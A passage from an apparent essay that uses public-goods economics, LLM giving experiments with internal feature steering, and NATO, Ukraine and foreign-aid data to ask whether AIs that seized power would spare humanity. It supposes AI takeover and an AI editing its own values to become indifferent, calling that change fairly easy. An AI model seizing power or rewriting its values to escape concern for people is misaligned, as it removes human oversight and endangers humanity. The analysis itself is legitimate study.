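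The same model was much less generous in other games. In the Trust Game, an investor decides how much money to send to a partner, who may send some back, and the model sent only 16.4% of its money. Stable concern for the other player would not by itself explain why the model sent less to somebody who might return some of it, though doubts about the partner and a different prompt might.

Zhang and colleagues also looked inside the model. They used a tool that separates its internal activity into signals called features, and picked out the 2,048 (0.024% of the total) that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts. They then kept the generous prompt but set some of these features to the values they had under the selfish one. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points when they changed the features most active in tasks that need step-by-step reasoning, by 1 point when they changed those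 most active in quick, associative tasks, and by 0.6 points when they changed randomly chosen features.

Next, they combined the useful features into a single adjustment that they could add to the model's activity or subtract from it. The prompt mentioned neither generosity nor selfishness. Adding the adjustment raised contributions in a public goods game, and subtracting it lowered them. In the Trust Game, the amount the model sent rose to 43.2% when they added the adjustment and fell to 2.8% when they subtracted it. The adjustment had almost no effect on three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, so it did not just push every number up or down.

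These results suggest that, in this model at least, giving to a stranger and contributing to a group depend partly on the same internal signals. If that held for more powerful AIs, public goods games would be somewhat better evidence of their concern for humans than they appear. The results also show that someone with access to a model's internals can make it less generous without changing its instructions. An AI that wanted to become indifferent before bargaining, like the earlier example of an AI that edits its own values, might find this change fairly easy to make.

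Zhang and colleagues found signals linked to fairness mainly among the reasoning-related features, and signals linked to self-interest both there and among the other features. They thought fairness might depend more on deliberation than on automatic responses. This seems to conflict with o1-mini's free riding, but the models and the kinds of evidence differ. Deliberation could support fairness in a small model trained to be helpful, and self-interest in a model trained to find the answer with the highest payoff. We cannot tell from either study whether fairness or self-interest would prevail in an AI far more capable than both models.

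Small games also can't detect the slight concern that matters for human survival. A player who wanted to give a thousandth of 20 tokens would have to give 0.02 of a token, so in a game that uses whole tokens they would give nothing. Yet giving up even a billionth of everything in reach might be enough to spare humanity. A model that gives nothing in the Dictator Game might therefore have all the concern humans need, while a model that gives half of an imaginary $100 might not give up one galaxy in a billion. Researchers could distinguish proportional from fixed concern only by varying the sums enormously, and even then a model can't be sure that it would treat an imaginary galaxy as it would a real one.

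The models in these experiments also differ from the AIs that might one day hold power. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their experiments between January and March 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. An AI that had seized power would have gone through further training, would know that its choices were real, and could take what it wanted from other players instead of waiting for them to contribute.

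A better experiment, still easy to run with current models, would let two models with different budgets give money to the same stranger. Suppose that both have the α of 0.464 that Llama's gift implies, and that one has 100 units and the other 40. Alone, they would give 46.4 and 18.6. If they care only about how much the stranger ends up with, the richer one should still give 46.4 and the poorer one nothing, because the poorer one stops giving once the stranger has about 34.6. If each cares about its own gift, both should give the same amounts as they would alone, and the stranger should get 65. The first result would mean that protection depends on the richer model, and the second that it depends on both.

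## What states did when the largest contributor paid, and when it stopped

Governments have much more at stake than students in a laboratory or language models playing with imaginary tokens. For decades the United States paid far more than any other country towards the defence of Western Europe and aid to poor countries, both of which many governments wanted. In 2025 it cut its foreign aid by more than half, nearly ended its support for Ukraine and raised doubts about its commitment to NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states. Under the contribution model, others who care would then pay more, but no more than their stand-alone amounts.

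### Rich allies and poor allies

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) treats defence against a common enemy as a public good among the allies. As with the AIs, a country that values defence far more than its allies do pays for all of it. It might value defence more because it is richer, is closer to the enemy or dislikes the enemy more.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested a milder prediction, that richer members would spend a larger share of their income on defence, among 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9% of its national income, Germany 5.5%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The correlation between the members' ranking by income and their ranking by share spent was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. That was statistically significant, and the 1960 figure was about 0.64. In 1964 the United States had 60% of the members' combined income and did about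 71% of their defence spending. Olson had described this pattern a year before the study as the "exploitation of the great by the small".

The strict model predicts a much more extreme result, with the United States as the only contributor. If every member had the same concern and the logarithmic preferences used for AIs, a country would have needed an income of about $518 billion to contribute anything alongside the United States. Germany, the second-richest member, had $89 billion. But the other 13 members together spent 5.6% of their income on defence.

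Allies spent so much partly because they also used their armies for their own purposes. Portugal had the second-highest defence burden in the alliance, 7.7%, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Allies also keep forces because they distrust each other, which led Olson and Zeckhauser to the odd conclusion that a quarrelsome alliance may have larger forces than a harmonious one. Later economists built this into the joint-product model, in which military spending buys some shared protection and some benefits that only the spender enjoys. The larger the private part, the less an ally gains by leaving defence to others. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler 1993) surveys the work on this model and on Olson and Zeckhauser's original one.

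NATO members funded shared depots and pipelines differently, by agreeing to pay fixed percentages of the cost, so an ally that wanted one more pipeline paid only its percentage of it. In 1960 the United States accounted for about 74% of the members' military budgets but only 37% of this shared cost, and richer members gave a smaller share of their income to it than poorer ones. This fits the idea that AIs could avoid free riding by agreeing to split the cost of each addition. It isn't clean evidence, though, because the depots were in Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries.

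### NATO as American support became less certain

Among NATO's top spenders, the link between a country's wealth and the share of GDP it spends on defence has weakened. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), from an Estonian research centre, lists five members that NATO expects to exceed 3.5% of GDP in 2026: Lithuania (5.33%), Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece. The American figure is 3.17%, according to The Insider's *Европа стремительно наращивает оборонные бюджеты* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the same NATO data. Since 2014 Lithuania has raised its spending by 777% and Poland by 284%, compared with 42% for Britain, 39% for France and 14% for the United States.

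Most of the biggest increases in defence spending came from countries close to Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2022. Olson and Zeckhauser had expected countries on an enemy's border to value defence more, and they thought free riding might disappear in a period of extreme insecurity. Britain, for instance, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew. In the terms used for AIs, the smaller contributors' concern rose.

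American support became less certain over the same years. In March 2026 President Trump called the allies "cowards" and the alliance a "paper tiger", according to Anadolu's *NATO defense spending*. In June his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe. At a 2025 summit in The Hague, the allies had promised to spend 5% of GDP on defence and related security by 2035, although Spain negotiated an exemption.

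European members and Canada increased their spending by nearly 20% in 2025, to over $571 billion in 2021 prices, according to NATO (2026). ICDS puts it at about $634 billion for 2026. Their share of the alliance's total was 30% in 2021 and is now forecast at 43%.

The dates don't fit well with the idea that the smaller contributors were stepping in for the United States. The German broadcaster DW reports that their spending also rose by more than 19% in the year before Trump returned to office, and growth is forecast to slow to about 11% in 2026. The United States hasn't cut its defence budget either, and NATO expects it to rise from $838 billion to $850 billion. Russia explains the start of the increase better than Washington does, though doubts about Washington may have helped to keep it going. Since the largest contributor hasn't left, NATO's experience can't show what would happen if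 it did.

The United States has threatened to withdraw troops from Europe, and European leaders feared losing as many as 25,000 of about 80,000. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reported in November that the cut would probably be nearer 5,000, partly because Washington approved of the allies' higher spending. Fakti.bg's *US postpones decision on its troops in Europe until 2027* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since put off its decision, perhaps until 2027. It also quotes Elbridge Colby, the official leading the review, as saying that the Europeans "almost immediately took steps to fill the gaps" left by forces already withdrawn.

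In the contribution model, the largest contributor gives less when others give more, but here it seems to have given more than it otherwise would have, because it had made its help conditional on theirs. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that a large ally could make such a threat convincing, but a government that plainly cares less about the alliance than its predecessors did can make it more convincing.

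Governments also respond to targets, which the model leaves out. For 2025, ten NATO members reported planned spending of between 2.00% and 2.05% of GDP, just enough to meet the alliance's old goal of 2%. Once actual spending was known, three members had missed the goal. These countries appear to have been spending to avoid criticism at least as much as to improve their defence.

### Ukraine, where the largest payer did stop

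Support for Ukraine is a better test, because the United States had given about as much as all of Europe combined and then almost stopped. Zaikova reported in *Military aid to Ukraine from the US in 2025 decreased by 99%* that American military aid had averaged €17.3 billion a year, with another €13.3 billion in financial and humanitarian aid. In 2025 there was one military package, worth €0.4 billion, and no new financial or humanitarian aid.

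Europe gave Ukraine more aid after the United States withdrew aid. *Ukraine support after 4 years of war* (2026), from the Kiel Institute, a German economic research institute that tracks this aid, found that European military aid in 2025 was 67% above its 2022–2024 average and other European aid was 59% above. Total military aid was still 13% below its average. If donors outside Europe and the United States are left out, these percentages imply that European military aid rose from roughly €18 billion a year to €31 billion, replacing a little over 70% of what the United States had withdrawn.

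The model predicts almost full replacement by contributors with only slight concern, and Europe's seventy percent is much closer to that than to zero. Europe could have afforded the rest. In early 2025 the Kiel Institute put Europe's existing contribution at roughly 0.1% of its GDP and called replacing American aid "ambitious but achievable". So the €31 billion probably reflects what European governments were willing to give in the first year more than what they could afford.

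A few governments paid most of it. Germany, Britain, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands formed the core group, according to Euromaidan Press' *Germany triples, Britain doubles* (2026). Some equally rich countries gave much less, which could be because they were free riding on the most concerned governments or because they were less concerned themselves.

European governments also acted together through the European Union, whose institutions sent Ukraine $34.6 billion in 2025, 65% more than the year before. Olson and Zeckhauser had suggested that a union of smaller allies would contribute more than the same allies acting separately, because a union considers the benefit to all its members. The EU's figure slightly overstates its contribution, since $20.4 billion of it was in loans.

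### Foreign aid, where the others cut too

Olson and Zeckhauser also looked at foreign aid, which is a public good among donors if they all want poor countries to develop. In 1960 data, they found a strong correlation (0.77) between a donor's national income and the share of it spent on aid. In 1962 data for 12 donors, the correlation was 0.44 and not statistically significant. They suspected that private motives mattered a great deal, because many donors gave mainly to their past or present colonies.

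The United States was never as dominant in foreign aid as in NATO, but it was the largest donor in 56 of the 66 years on record. In 2024 it gave about 30% of all official development assistance, which covers grants and cheap loans from governments to poorer countries. American aid fell by 56.9% in 2025, the largest cut by any donor in any year, according to *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) from the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the records. Total aid fell from $215.1 billion to $174.3 billion, or 23.1% after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, and the American cut made up three quarters of the drop.

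The other donors did not fill the gap. Of the other 33, 25 reduced their own aid and eight, including Spain, Sweden and Norway, gave more. Germany cut by 17.4%, France by 10.9%, Britain by 10.8% and Japan by 5.6%. It was the first year in which these four and the United States, the five largest donors, all cut aid. The OECD's figures imply that donors other than the United States gave about 8% less in total. Twelve governments outside the OECD's donor committee raised their combined aid by 4.5%, or about $0.6 billion, compared with an American cut of nearly $40 billion.

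Part of the 8% has little to do with poor countries. Governments can count the cost of housing refugees at home as aid, and that cost fell by about $6.5 billion as fewer people needed help. Even if the other donors accounted for all of that drop, it would explain only half of their cuts.

Health aid shows the gap most clearly. The United States had provided around 35% of it each year for a decade, according to estimates by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a Seattle research group, in Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2025). It then cut its contribution by 67%, or more than $9 billion, and total health aid fell by 21%. The American cut alone would have caused a fall of about that size, so the other donors, including private foundations, neither replaced the money nor added much to the loss. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about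 global health financing* (2025) quotes the IHME's total for 2025 as $39.1 billion, which puts the shortfall at about $10 billion, and its forecast for 2030 as $36.2 billion.

The OECD uses a narrower measure, counting only the health aid that governments give directly to other countries. In *The latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026), it expects this aid to be 29% to 46% lower in 2026 than in 2024, a loss of $5 billion to $8 billion. Money for malaria would fall by 60%. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda would lose about half of their health aid while dealing with an Ebola outbreak.

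| What the United States was paying for | American change in 2025 | Other donors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military aid to Ukraine (against 2022–24 average) | −98% | Europe +67% | −13% |
| Development aid to Ukraine (against 2024) | −91% | Governments about +33%, EU institutions +65% | +19% |
| All development aid (against 2024) | −57% | About −8% | −23% |
| Health aid (against 2024) | −67% | Roughly unchanged | −21% |

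### Why the others paid for one and not the other

The same governments appear in both halves of the table. Germany increased its support for Ukraine while cutting its overall aid by more than a sixth. The two cases differed because the remaining contributors cared more about Ukraine. A Russian victory would threaten European countries directly, so their stand-alone amounts for Ukraine were large. Their stand-alone amounts for clinics in Uganda were evidently smaller, and they may even have cut aid to clinics to pay for some of their support for Ukraine. Health Policy Watch's *Record ODA Cuts* describes the big donors as putting regional security ahead of development.

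The other donors' small concern explains why they would respond only a little, but not why they gave less after the Americans left. In the model, they would give less only if their own concern or resources had also fallen, and there are signs that both did. Total aid had already dropped by 6.1% in 2024. ISGlobal (2026), a health research institute in Barcelona, estimates that French aid will fall by about a third between 2023 and 2026 and German aid by more than 36%, so these cuts began before the American one. Tight budgets, the need to rearm and voters' impatience with aid affected several donors at the same time. Donors that shared these pressures with the largest one could not be relied on to replace it.

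Another possibility is that governments care mainly about their own programmes rather than the total, like people who give for the "warm glow" of giving. They would then have no reason to respond when another donor quit. This would fit health aid, where other donors barely responded. Probably both explanations are partly right, and one year of data can't separate them. Budgets also take time to change, but the OECD projects a further fall of 6.9% in 2026, so other donors seem unlikely to make up the loss later.

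American cuts caused most of the change in health aid and much of the change in foreign aid. They had much less effect on total military aid to Ukraine, which fell 13% when the United States, the largest donor, stopped almost all of its giving. The United States has not made a similar cut in its contributions to NATO's budgets.

### How far states resemble AIs

Ukraine is the more hopeful case, but it resembles the position of AIs less. A European government that arms Ukraine is protecting itself. An AI that protects humans out of concern gets only the outcome it wanted, so it is closer to a donor that pays for malaria treatment in a country where it has no stake.

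The remaining payers in Europe could afford to replace the United States because they were also rich. The United States has only about half of NATO's combined GDP. If one AI had 90% of all resources, another had 10%, and both cared equally, the second could replace only about a ninth of what the first had spent. With 99% and 1%, it could replace about a ninety-ninth. Even that might be enough for humanity's bare survival, which may take very little, whereas a ninth of Ukraine's military aid would not hold a front line.

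Concern can change quickly in a democracy. One election changed American aid, though not completely, because Congress has its own views. Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo* describes a later budget bill with $5.8 billion for HIV programmes and $300 million for Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries. An AI does not face elections, but its concern might change through further training or by editing itself, and no legislature would preserve part of its old budget.

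Governments also bargain, make public pledges and embarrass one another. That seems to have worked for defence, where the United States could threaten to withdraw troops, but it did little for aid. The chair of the OECD's donor committee could "only plead" with members to reverse their cuts. AIs might be immune to embarrassment but much better than governments at making binding agreements.

Finally, the recipients of these goods had resources of their own. Ukraine has an army, and poor countries pay for part of their health care, so each loses only part of its protection when a donor leaves. A donor that regrets its decision can also restore the money in the next budget. Some patients would die in the meantime, but the country would survive. Humans who depended entirely on AIs would have no army or budget to fall back on, and if an AI changed its mind after the oceans had boiled, nobody would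 be left to help.
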